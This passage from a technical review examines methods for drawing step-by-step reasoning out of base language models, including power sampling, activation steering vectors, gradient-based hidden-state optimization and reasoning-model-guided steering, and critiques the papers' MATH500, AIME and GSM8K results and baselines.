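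Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also skip any block in which the model was never very uncertain, and try five new endings at a time. Their method was best or tied for best in 5 of 9 comparisons and up to 12.6 times faster than random rewriting. The speedup is more reliable than the accuracy figures, which are the best over four settings of the entropy threshold and so partly reflect luck. When they repeated the experiment with eight random seeds, the gain on MATH500 held up at the three lower thresholds, but the scores on HumanEval and GPQA were about the same as the original method's.

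### Power sampling on the AIME

Most of this evidence comes from MATH500, where a base model already solves many problems. In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Karan and Du's original sampler on harder ones. They allowed 8,192 tokens per response and used a temperature of 0.6 for ordinary sampling. The sampling scores are averages of eight runs, in percent:

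| Test and base model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen3-4B | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 74.60 | 75.98 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.80 | 46.15 | 49.65 | 59.27 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
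| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

On MATH500, power sampling gained between 2 and 4 points over ordinary sampling for all three models. On the AIME, it helped in one case out of four. On the 2025 contest, Qwen3-4B-Base got 33 of 240 responses right (13.75%) with power sampling and 23 of 240 (9.58%) with ordinary sampling. Greedy decoding scored 13.33%. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.00%, and greedy decoding scored 11.11%.

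The longer responses also failed more often. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4% with power sampling, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is to be expected from a method that favors likely text. Once a model has repeated a sentence several times, it predicts the next repetition with near certainty, so continuing the loop barely lowers the probability of the response, and any rewrite that breaks the loop lowers it more.

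The test may be somewhat unfair to the method. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, but their higher length limit made each block 512 tokens long instead of 192. Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more rewrites.

Zhou and colleagues got a better result on the 2026 AIME, where Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3.2% at temperature 1, 6.4% at temperature 0.25, 9.5% with random cuts and 10.3% with cuts at entropy jumps. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a lowered temperature. Even compared with low temperature, though, the cuts gained 3 to 4 points, or about one problem in 30. The two groups also used different contests and length limits. Zhang and colleagues' model started from around 20%, perhaps because of the prompt or because the older contests were in its training data. So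 power sampling may give a small gain on hard problems under some conditions, but it fell far short of RL in the October test. Using the RL model's choice at about 4% of tokens, by contrast, recovered most of RL's gain.

### Is likelier text better reasoned?

Karan and Du point out that RL-trained models write responses that are very likely under the base model. Guo and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to contain more total uncertainty than right ones. Both observations fit the idea that likely text is better reasoned, but both pool many problems together, and easier problems tend to produce both more confident text and more correct answers. Sampling likelier text improves accuracy only if, among responses to the same problem, the likelier ones are right more often.

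Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran a simple version of that comparison. They drew several low-temperature responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each MATH500 problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, which scored 67.2%, compared with 63.1% for a single response. Choosing by total probability instead scored 62.6%. Azizi and colleagues did gain from total probability, scoring 67.0% with the most likely of 64 ordinary responses, perhaps because these were sampled at a higher temperature and included more obvious nonsense to reject. So likelihood carries some information about correctness, but part of it is lost when the responses differ in length.

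The power distribution uses a response's total probability, so length should be a serious problem for it. Olmo-3-7B answered the music problem wrongly in five tokens and correctly in 335. If each token of the short response had a probability of 0.5 and each token of the long one 0.95, the short response would be about 900,000 times as likely, even though the model was far less sure of each token. Raising both total probabilities to the fourth power makes the ratio more than 10²³. These token probabilities are invented, but the total probability of any solution shrinks as it gets longer.

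Talwar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained a small add-on, instead of sampling, to make the model's own distribution match the power distribution as closely as possible. The base model's responses became so short that the researchers could not report a score. The instruction-tuned version, which had already learned how long an answer should be, scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling.

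The practical samplers avoid the collapse because they stop well short of their target, which seems to be part of why the method works. Responses from Karan and Du's sampler were longer than the base model's, at 679 tokens compared with 600. The sampler only compares a draft with rewrites of the same draft, so once it has started on a worked solution, a five-token guess rarely comes up as an alternative.

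Likelihood can also mislead when responses are about equally long. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) sampled eight responses to each problem from three recent models, none of them tested as a plain base model, and combined the responses by majority vote or a similar method. Weighting the responses based on the power distribution, which favors likelier ones, lowered the score in seven of nine settings. The largest fall was for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on recent olympiad problems, from 34.1% to 15.7%. Picking one of that model's responses at random would have scored 21.5%.

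They explain this with the unfavourable version of the "Half" and "Let" example. Correct answers often have several moderately likely solutions behind them, while a wrong answer may have one very likely solution. A vote counts the correct solutions together, but sharpening favours the single most likely solution, so the wrong answer can win. In one setting, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct response from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from leading its strongest rival by an average of 13.2 points to trailing it by 7.2.

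### The model's part and the search's part

Every token these programs return comes from the base model's unchanged weights. The search adds repeated attempts and a rule for choosing among them, and the rule uses no outside information about the answer. Making use of a high pass@k requires an answer key to identify the correct attempts, but CoT-decoding and power sampling show that the model's own probabilities can partly replace that key.

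The choice of target distribution seems to matter less than the search itself. Talwar and colleagues found that Power-SMC's 64 responses quickly became near-copies of a few, and changing α made little difference to how likely the final responses were. They then tried a simpler method that writes 16 responses at once and keeps and copies the four most likely every 64 tokens. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, almost the same as the 70.6% they measured for Power-SMC. Choosing among finished responses reached only 67.2%, so dropping weak attempts early seems to help. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' rewriting beat choosing the best of many finished low-temperature responses in five of six comparisons that used the same number of tokens.

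Much of the reported gain, however, comes from lowering the temperature rather than from search. Three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. At temperature 1, it scored 49.8% for Karan and Du, 39.0% for Talwar and colleagues, and 35.9% for Zhou and colleagues. At temperature 0.25, it scored 62.8%, 63.1% and 62.3%, respectively. In Talwar and colleagues' test, the lower temperature accounts for 24.1 of the 31.6 points between ordinary sampling and Power-SMC, and the search accounts for the other 7.5.

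Temperature 1 is a poor default for mathematics because a long solution can contain hundreds of sampled tokens, and one unlikely token can ruin the rest. An elicitation gap measured from temperature 1 mostly reflects that noise. Low temperature or greedy decoding is a better baseline, and any gain over it should be reported with the number of tokens used. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, power sampling gained 1.65 points over greedy decoding by rewriting each block ten times. The RL-trained version scored 12.57 points above the base model's greedy decoding with a single response.

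## Optimizing hidden states toward step-by-step answers

Sampling methods search among the responses a model can already write. A researcher can also intervene earlier, by changing the model's hidden states. If hidden states differ consistently between worked solutions and quick guesses, shifting them toward those of worked solutions might make the model write out its steps without being asked to in the prompt.

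### Adding an average difference

The simplest method is a subtraction. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave a model about 300 questions twice, once with a request to think step by step and once with a request to answer immediately. At one layer, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens in each case, subtracted the second average from the first, and averaged the result over all the questions. This gives a steering vector v. On a new question, without either request, the program replaces the hidden state h at that layer with

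h + c × v

where c sets the strength of the push.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If step-by-step states average (3, 1) and direct-answer states average (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). With c = 0.5, a state of (1, 2) becomes (2, 1.5), halfway between the two averages.

On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 73.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 79.2% when Zhang and Viteri added the vector once, while the model was reading the question. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 50.7% with the prompt and 51.4% with the vector. The comparison slightly favors steering, because Zhang and Viteri searched for the best layer and strength but apparently didn't tune the prompt similarly. Both models are also instruction-tuned, and such models often write out steps anyway. In one published example, the unsteered Mistral response already had numbered steps.

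Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, instead built their vectors by comparing hidden states from tasks the model had solved with states from either tasks it had failed or strings of random letters. The comparison with random letters is crude, since it separates sensible text from nonsense as well as good reasoning from bad.

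They did test two base models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, but these were too weak for GSM8K and improved only slightly at predicting a name in a sentence. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on GSM8K, though its accuracy rose and fell erratically as the vector's strength changed. A vector made from short deduction puzzles, such as working out which animal a mouse fears, helped Mistral about as much as one made from GSM8K.

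### When the push is too strong

The vector is the same whatever state the model is in. In the two-number example, c = 4 would turn (1, 2) into (9, −2), which is far from both averages. It would also push (3, 1), a state already typical of step-by-step text, to (11, −3). The layers above learned to process the states that ordinary text produces, so they may produce nonsense from these. The damage can build up because each new token depends on the text and the altered states before it. For Llama 3, Zhang and Viteri used a strength of 20 when they added the vector once but only 1 when they added it at every token.

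Prompts change hidden states less uniformly than constant vectors do. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took responses that a model had written under a prompt for some trait, such as flattery, and ran the model over the same text with and without that prompt. The hidden states differed greatly between the two runs for some tokens and barely for others. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a small function to set the steering strength from the current hidden state, and this beat constant vectors on three benchmarks.

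That doesn't remove the side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods for making responses express a given concept, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. They also checked the effects on fluency, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Stronger steering generally did more damage, and no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt without also doing more damage. The study didn't test steering toward step-by-step reasoning, but steering that makes text less fluent could easily spoil a long calculation.

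### Searching for a better hidden state

*Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (Wang, Ma and Xu, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a search for a hidden state that resembles those in step-by-step text but stays close to the original state.

They trained classifiers to define that resemblance. They took questions from GSM8K's training set and had the base model Mistral-7B write ten responses to each, starting with the same first tokens as CoT-decoding. GPT-4o labelled each response as step-by-step or not, which gave 2,000 labelled examples. For each of four base models, they ran these texts through the model and trained a small neural network to tell the two kinds apart from a single hidden state. The network's output f(h) runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means the hidden state h resembles those produced by step-by-step text.

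The program then tries to maximize

log f(h) − λ × d(h, h₀)

Here h₀ is the original hidden state, d is half the squared distance between h and h₀, and λ sets how heavily distance counts. The formula comes from Bayes' rule: the probability of a state given step-by-step text is proportional to the probability of step-by-step text given that state, times the state's prior probability. The classifier estimates the first factor, and Wang, Ma and Xu assume the second follows a normal distribution centred on h₀.

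For each token, the program does the following at the layers where the classifier works best:

1. It computes the hidden state and its score. If f is at least 0.5, it leaves the state alone.
2. Otherwise it moves the state uphill on the formula above, in small updates, until f passes a target τ of 0.9 or it has made 200 updates.
3. It passes the new state to the layers above, and the model generates its token.

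Each update is

h_new = h + α × (slope of the objective at h) + √α × z

where z is random noise from a standard normal distribution, meant to help the search escape dead ends. The step size α shrinks as the score approaches the target:

α = 0.1 × |τ − f(h)| / (1 + f(h₀))

To illustrate one update, suppose the hidden state is a single number and f(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)). The state started at −2 (score 0.12), and earlier updates have moved it to −1 (score 0.27). The slope of log f is 1 − f, or 0.73. With λ = 0.01, the paper's setting, the distance penalty subtracts 0.01 × 1, leaving 0.72. The step size is 0.1 × 0.63 / 1.12 ≈ 0.056, so the state moves up by about 0.04, to −0.96, and the score rises to about 0.28.

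The noise has a typical size of √0.056 ≈ 0.24, six times the deliberate move in this example, so progress would show only over many updates. (The paper's pseudocode divides by f(h₀) plus a tiny constant instead of 1 + f(h₀), which would make α about nine times as large here.)

A heavier penalty can stop the search early. In the same example with λ = 0.1, the two slopes cancel when h reaches about 0.9, where the score is only 0.71. Wang, Ma and Xu similarly found that the classifier's score for Mistral-7B's real hidden states levelled off sooner and at a lower value once λ exceeded 0.1.

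### Scores for four base models

They tested the method on four sets of mathematics word problems, two of commonsense questions and two of simple logic. The prompt was just "Question:", the question and "Answer:", and the models used greedy decoding. They extracted the final answer with a second prompt, as Kojima and colleagues had done, so the grader probably missed few correct answers. These are some of the scores before and after the optimization, in percent:

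| Base model | GSM8K | MultiArith | CommonsenseQA | Coin Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.32 → 18.24 | 15.55 → 23.33 | 56.06 → 57.19 | 48.75 → 50.87 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.62 → 28.79 | 30.55 → 45.11 | 52.92 → 54.78 | 45.54 → 48.81 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.26 → 51.33 | 89.00 → 91.66 | 71.67 → 73.48 | 52.78 → 55.63 |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.69 → 6.74 | 7.78 → 16.67 | 27.93 → 29.84 | 49.34 → 51.27 |

Across all four models, the average gain was 5.1 points on the mathematics sets and 2.5 points on the others. Some of the smaller gains mean little. Coin Flip consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a coin is still heads up, so guessing would score about 50%. The steered models scored between 49% and 56%.

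Qwen1.5-4B gained the least in mathematics, but it already solved 89% of MultiArith problems with the plain prompt. Like later Qwen models, it probably needed little help to start writing a solution.

Wang, Ma and Xu also compared their method with five other ways of changing hidden states, and theirs scored highest in 28 of 32 cases. On GSM8K with Mistral-7B, the plain difference in means reached 13.4%. The best alternative reached 16.8%, only 1.4 points behind their method, or about 19 problems out of 1,319. Changing which layers the program optimized made a larger difference, with scores ranging from 15.9% for the top tenth of layers to 18.9% for the top 40%.

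The competing methods may also have been poorly tuned. Three of them add a fixed vector, and the main comparison used a strength of 1 for all three. But the size of the change at that strength depends on the vector's length. Højer and colleagues explain that a difference in means has whatever length the subtraction produces, while a principal component has length 1 unless it is rescaled. Their best strength for one vector was −2.6, and Zhang and Viteri's best strengths ranged from 0.5 to 20.

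Wang, Ma and Xu varied the strength of only one rival method, a vector taken from a logistic regression classifier. Its accuracy rose as the strength went from 0 to 2 but stayed below that of their own method, then fell below the unsteered model's at higher strengths. This is reasonable evidence against this vector, and it shows how quickly adding a fixed vector can reduce accuracy as the strength increases. The other two rivals might have done better with tuning.

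Their own method did less damage to the text. When they raised the classifier's target from 0.5 to 0.99, Mistral-7B's GSM8K score rose from 13.6% to 18.5%, while perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, rose only from 5.32 to 5.65. Raising λ above 0.01 made both the answers and the language worse, which is harder to explain because the distance penalty is meant to protect the language.

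The search is also slow. Optimizing the hidden states took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds to generate a token normally.

### How much reasoning the search brought out

The steered Mistral-7B responses contained less reasoning than the method's name suggests. GPT-4o rated the reasoning in each response from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.25. Its instructions were to give 0 to a bare answer, 0.5 to a single equation ("48 + 24 = 72"), and 1 to a full solution in sentences.

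Responses did get longer, from an average of 16 tokens to 68. In one successful case, the problem describes a host who invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest at $2 each. The unsteered model answered $12, while the steered model wrote that 16 × 0.75 = 12 and 12 × 2 = 24, and gave the correct answer of $24.

An average of 0.25 could come from a short equation in half of the responses and nothing in the rest, or from full solutions in a quarter of them. Either way, the model answered many questions without written steps, so Mistral-7B could probably score higher than 18.2%.

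It's also unclear what the classifier learned. In the main text, Wang, Ma and Xu describe the positive examples as responses with explicit steps and correct solutions, and the negative ones as direct answers or irrelevant text. If that's accurate, the classifier could have raised its score by recognizing correct or relevant responses, whether or not they showed steps. But under the labelling instructions in the appendix, a response's label depends only on whether it shows its steps, which would make this less of a problem.

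One way to test whether the classifier detects written steps or correctness would be to score wrong step-by-step responses and correct direct ones. A classifier that detects written steps should give the first group high scores and the second group low ones. If it tracks correctness instead, the accuracy gains would still be real, but they would be weaker evidence that written steps caused them.

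### Whether one vector can work for every question

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that fixed vectors can match full RL on standard mathematics benchmarks if the vectors themselves are trained with RL while the model's other weights stay frozen. So a fixed vector can be enough, although Wang, Ma and Xu argue that it is too rigid because it can't adapt to the question. The problem may instead be that subtracting two averages is a poor way to find the vector. Unlike subtraction, though, training the vector requires answers to check against.

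In *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a fixed vector and a question-dependent vector to the model's hidden states. The fixed vector is the average difference in hidden states between long chains of thought, which include planning, checking and backtracking, and short ones. The second vector is the average of the hidden states from solutions to the eight most similar questions in a store of solved ones. After each addition, the method rescales the hidden state to its original length, so only its direction changes.

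Tang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models. On a 500-problem set from MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.8% with a step-by-step prompt, 69.8% with worked examples and 76.2% with both vectors. It scored 73.4% without the fixed vector and 74.2% without the question-specific one, so each seems to help a little. On the 2024 AIME, the score rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, but that is only four more problems, and Hochlehnert and colleagues saw some differences at least as large between random seeds. Even with rescaling, accuracy fell when Tang and colleagues pushed the hidden states too strongly.

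Directions built for a single question can have a much larger effect, at least when the correct answer is used to build them. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B write a chain of thought for each question. They copied hidden states from that chain, one at a time, into a prompt that asked for only the answer, and recorded which ones made the model answer correctly. They averaged the successful states and subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones. Turning the answer-only prompt's last hidden state in that direction raised average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. The full chain of thought scored 69% and used ten times as many tokens.

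Finding these directions took an answer key and many attempts per question, so the 85% is closer to a pass@k score than to the accuracy the model could reach on new questions. Some of the copied states came from late in the chain, so they may also have contained the answer itself. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy fell back to 46%. But this was a harsh test of averaging, because they turned the hidden state all the way to the average direction, while ordinary steering only adds a vector to it.

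### Compared with a good prompt

Wang, Ma and Xu do not compare their method with the obvious baseline, a chain-of-thought prompt. They report 18.2% for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, below the 25.1% that Wang and Zhou got from CoT-decoding with a similar bare prompt. Mistral 7B Instruct reaches 50.7% with a step-by-step prompt, but instruction tuning may account for much of the difference. For a base model, the fairest comparison would be with a prompt containing worked examples, since the original GPT-3 gained much more from those than from "Let's think step by step".

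*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares steering with worked examples that include written steps on two Gemma 2 models, and the worked examples did better. A difference-in-means steering vector brought Gemma-2-9B to 58.7% on GSM8K, but by making the model consistently write the word "First". In this case, the vector seems to have been a complicated way of supplying one word, which Kojima and colleagues had put in the prompt.

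More selective steering comes closer to a prompt. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were more active under a chain-of-thought prompt, then strengthened one of them while the model generated its first token. These are GSM8K scores for three of their six models, in percent:

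| Model | Direct prompt | Difference in means | One feature | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4 | 16.2 | 74.0 | 78.1 |

The difference in means worked well for Llama but had no effect on Qwen, whose prompt contained a no-thinking tag. The single feature worked for all three models. With the feature, Llama's responses averaged 83 tokens, compared with 234 under the chain-of-thought prompt.

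The near-tie for Qwen may make steering look better than it is. On harder science questions, the same model's chain-of-thought responses averaged 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut most of them off. Its GSM8K responses averaged 421 tokens, so the limit may also have cut some of those off.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a chain-of-thought prompt did worse than steering on syllogisms in every setting, by 12% to 64% in relative terms. However, that steering targeted the model's internal representation of logical validity rather than step-by-step writing.

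Steering can also show whether a model could already produce the steps of a solution. Worked examples leave this open because the model may learn the procedure from them, as in the task of joining the last letters of the words in a name. A vector averaged over 300 questions can't contain the solution to a new one, so if the steered model writes a correct solution, it must already have been able to produce those steps.

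Steering seems to raise scores little once the prompt is good. When He and colleagues strengthened the feature on top of a chain-of-thought prompt, GSM8K scores rose by 4.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.7 for Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. For the other four models, the change was between −0.1 and 1.4 points.

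## Steering a base model at moments chosen by a reasoning model

A steering vector averaged over many questions makes step-by-step writing more likely, but it doesn't indicate whether a solution next needs a calculation, a new plan or a check. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning model, which is trained to write long chains of thought before it answers, to make that choice. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, the method raised Qwen2.5-32B's MATH500 score from 63.4% to 84.4%, close to the reasoning model's 86.4%.

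Venhoff and colleagues concluded that base models already have reasoning skills and that training teaches them when to use them. In 2026 they limited this conclusion to models trained by RL. The claim is hard to test because the reasoning model that sets the timing of the steering can solve most of the problems alone.

### Sorting sentences into kinds of step

The researchers didn't start from a list of reasoning steps. They had reasoning models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, and split the responses into about 430,000 sentences. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens, which gave one vector x per sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. Its two steps are

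z = TopK(W₁(x − b₁))

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns x into one number per feature. TopK keeps the three largest and sets the rest to zero. W₂ then maps those three to x̂, an approximation of x. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂. These autoencoders had only 5 to 50 features, so each feature had to cover a broad group of similar sentences.

OpenAI's o4-mini read examples from each group and gave it a title. One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate the solutions of its larger reasoning model, R1. The distilled model's 15 groups included "Planning Next Steps", "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps". A person later labelled a different model's 15 groups without seeing o4-mini's titles, and 14 of the labels matched the titles at least partly.

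Venhoff and colleagues then trained one steering vector per group to make the base model write that kind of sentence. They also trained a "bias" vector to move the base model's writing towards the reasoning model's overall style.

### Two models writing one response

To choose a steered token, the October 2025 version worked as follows:

1. The reasoning model processes the text so far, and its sparse autoencoder shows which kind of step is most active.
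2. The program adds that kind's vector to the base model's hidden states at several strengths, and each strength gives a candidate for the next token.
3. The program keeps the candidate to which the reasoning model gives the highest probability.

The reasoning model therefore influenced both the kind of step and the word that began or continued it. These are the MATH500 results, in percent. Gap recovery is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain over the base model.

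| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
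| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 | 12.0 |

The best pair combined Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. Llama-3.1-8B had by far the most room to improve, at 52 points, but gained only 1.8. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less clean steering directions.

The table lists two scores, 59.4% and 63.4%, for the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Using the lower score as the baseline for QwQ would raise the recovery slightly, to 93%. Using the higher one for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would lower that pair's recovery from 57% to 50%. Both scores may also be too low. In the template comparison described earlier, Hu and colleagues got 70.1% from this model by giving it only the problem. The comparison is rough because the graders and settings differ, but a better prompt might have closed over a quarter of the gap to QwQ without any steering.

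### What the ablations leave for timing

Venhoff and colleagues also removed parts of the best hybrid to see what each contributed:

| Version | MATH500 (%) | Share of the gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | 0 |
| Bias vector only | 76.8 | 58 |
| Bias vector, random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2 | 60 |
| Bias vector, trained vectors chosen at random | 77.8 | 63 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 | 91 |
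| QwQ-32B | 86.4 | 100 |

The bias vector closed more than half of the gap without any information about which kind of step the solution needed. Venhoff and colleagues had o4-mini compare responses with and without the vector. The plain base model wrote terse numbered steps and often jumped straight to a formula. With the vector, it restated the problem, explained why it was using a method and checked intermediate results. The researchers describe this as a change of style and structure, but checking a result can also lead the model to correct it, so the 13.4 points may not come from presentation alone.

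Adding trained vectors matched to the right kind of step raised the bias vector's score by 7.6 points. When the program chose among the trained vectors at random, they added only 1.0 point, and random vectors added 0.4. So the specific, well-timed steering that gives the paper its title accounts for roughly a third of the gap, or 38 of the 500 problems. This gain is probably more than noise, but the exact share is uncertain because the two scores for Qwen2.5-32B differ by 20 problems.

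### How much the reasoning model contributed

The small number of vectors doesn't rule out that the reasoning model guided the base model's responses to the answers. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of different problems, so the base model must be supplying the reasoning. The vectors alone can't contain the answers, but the reasoning model's choices depend on the problem. With QwQ, the program steered about 98 tokens per MATH500 response and tried six strengths each time. Those choices could carry as much information as about 250 yes-or-no answers, and ten such answers are enough to pick out any whole number below 1,024. The real amount was surely much smaller, since the program kept the weakest strength about 70% of the time, perhaps because the stronger ones often gave the same token.

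Results for the smaller models suggest that the reasoning model's choice of tokens mattered. With a narrow range of strengths, steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MATH500 score from 27.8% to 22.4%. The 29.6% in the table came from using the same vectors but letting the reasoning model choose from 50 settings for each steered token (ten strengths, each with five options for how much of the earlier text to steer). The same change also raised the Qwen2.5-14B hybrid's score from 69.4% to 75.4%.

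As the paper describes them, none of the three ablations removed this choice of tokens. A useful control would let QwQ choose among six ordinary samples from the base model at the same positions, without steering vectors. If this control scored close to 84.4%, the steering would have been mostly unnecessary.

### The 2026 revision

The October version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, and suggested that imitation might do the same. But four of its five reasoning models had learned by imitation, and its evidence about RL came from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had trained first on written demonstrations and then with RL. The final version adds four models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which learned by RL alone, and classes QwQ as mixed. An earlier abstract counted five RL-trained models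 and four distilled ones, presumably with QwQ among the five.

The program now checks whether the two models predict the same next token and, if so, writes it. Otherwise, it steers the base model with the vector for the most active kind of step, and a small trained network sets the steering strength. The reasoning model no longer chooses among candidates. To train the vectors, the researchers ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model, found the positions where the two models' predictions differed, and adjusted the vectors to make the reasoning model's token more likely there.

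These are the average recoveries over GSM8K, MATH500 and a further set of competition problems:

| Training of the reasoning model | Models | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | about 76% |
| Imitation, then RL | QwQ-32B | about 20% |
| Imitation alone | R1-Distill, 1.5B to 32B | about 11% |

The two smallest imitation pairs recovered almost nothing, and the two largest recovered 15% to 20%. The RL-trained models did much better than the imitation models at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the only sizes where the two could be compared.

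QwQ's recovery fell from 91% to about 20%. The test sets and the training of the vectors also changed, so the cause isn't certain, but the drop is consistent with the reasoning model's choice of tokens having accounted for much of the October recovery. The 76% for Open-Reasoner-Zero is stronger evidence for the original idea because the base model had to produce the steered tokens without that selection. Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest of the 7B base model suggests that some of the 76% may still come from fixing a format problem that a better prompt would also have fixed.

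Venhoff and colleagues infer, by elimination, that RL uses behaviours the base model already has, while imitation adds behaviours from the teacher that the base model lacks. The imitation-trained models scored about as well as the RL-trained ones, and their sentences sorted into equally clear groups, but the vectors were much worse at making the base model predict an imitation-trained model's next token. In the lay summary of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they write that the low recovery for imitation-trained models "means that training had taught them genuinely new skills".

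That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Low recovery shows that 5 to 15 vectors couldn't reproduce what the training did, and new skills are only one possible reason. An imitation-trained model also picks up its teacher's wording, which changes the next token at many positions where the reasoning may be no different. An RL-trained model learns from its own attempts, so its text stays closer to what the base model would write, and steering has less to change.

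In other comparisons, imitation also changes the model more, but it is unclear whether the changes are new skills. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with RL and with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights more, helped more on mathematics and did more damage on other subjects. They present this as a preliminary sign that RL amplifies old skills while supervised fine-tuning replaces them. They also froze parts of the model to find the cause of the damage, but the results were inconclusive.

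### A direction that only the trained model acts on

"Already there" could mean that the base model's hidden states encode that a solution needs rethinking, or that the base model can act on that by rethinking it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case that distinguishes the two. They studied backtracking, in which a model drops its current approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

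They collected 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and had GPT-4o mark where the model had backtracked. They then ran the responses through the original Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its hidden states at layer 10. The steering vector was the average state from about 13 to 8 tokens before a backtrack, minus the overall average. This window usually fell at the start of the preceding sentence, before any "Wait" appeared.

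Adding this vector to the distilled model's hidden states made the model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding it to the base model's hidden states had no such effect at any strength tested. A vector computed from the distilled model's own hidden states behaved the same way. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

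The vector from the base model did not directly raise the probability of "wait", so it seems to represent something that comes earlier in the process. Ward and colleagues considered whether it might represent uncertainty, but said in a LessWrong post that they still weren't sure. The vector's direction was also active in much ordinary text, and the distilled model sometimes backtracked without it, so it can only be part of the mechanism. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often, but the effect was much smaller than the vector's.

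For this model, training seems to have attached a new response to a signal the base model already had. That fits the 2026 finding that imitation adds something, but it also means "new mechanism" may be too simple a description. However, the base model was only reading someone else's solutions here. Its hidden states might register an upcoming change of course in those texts but never in solutions it writes itself.

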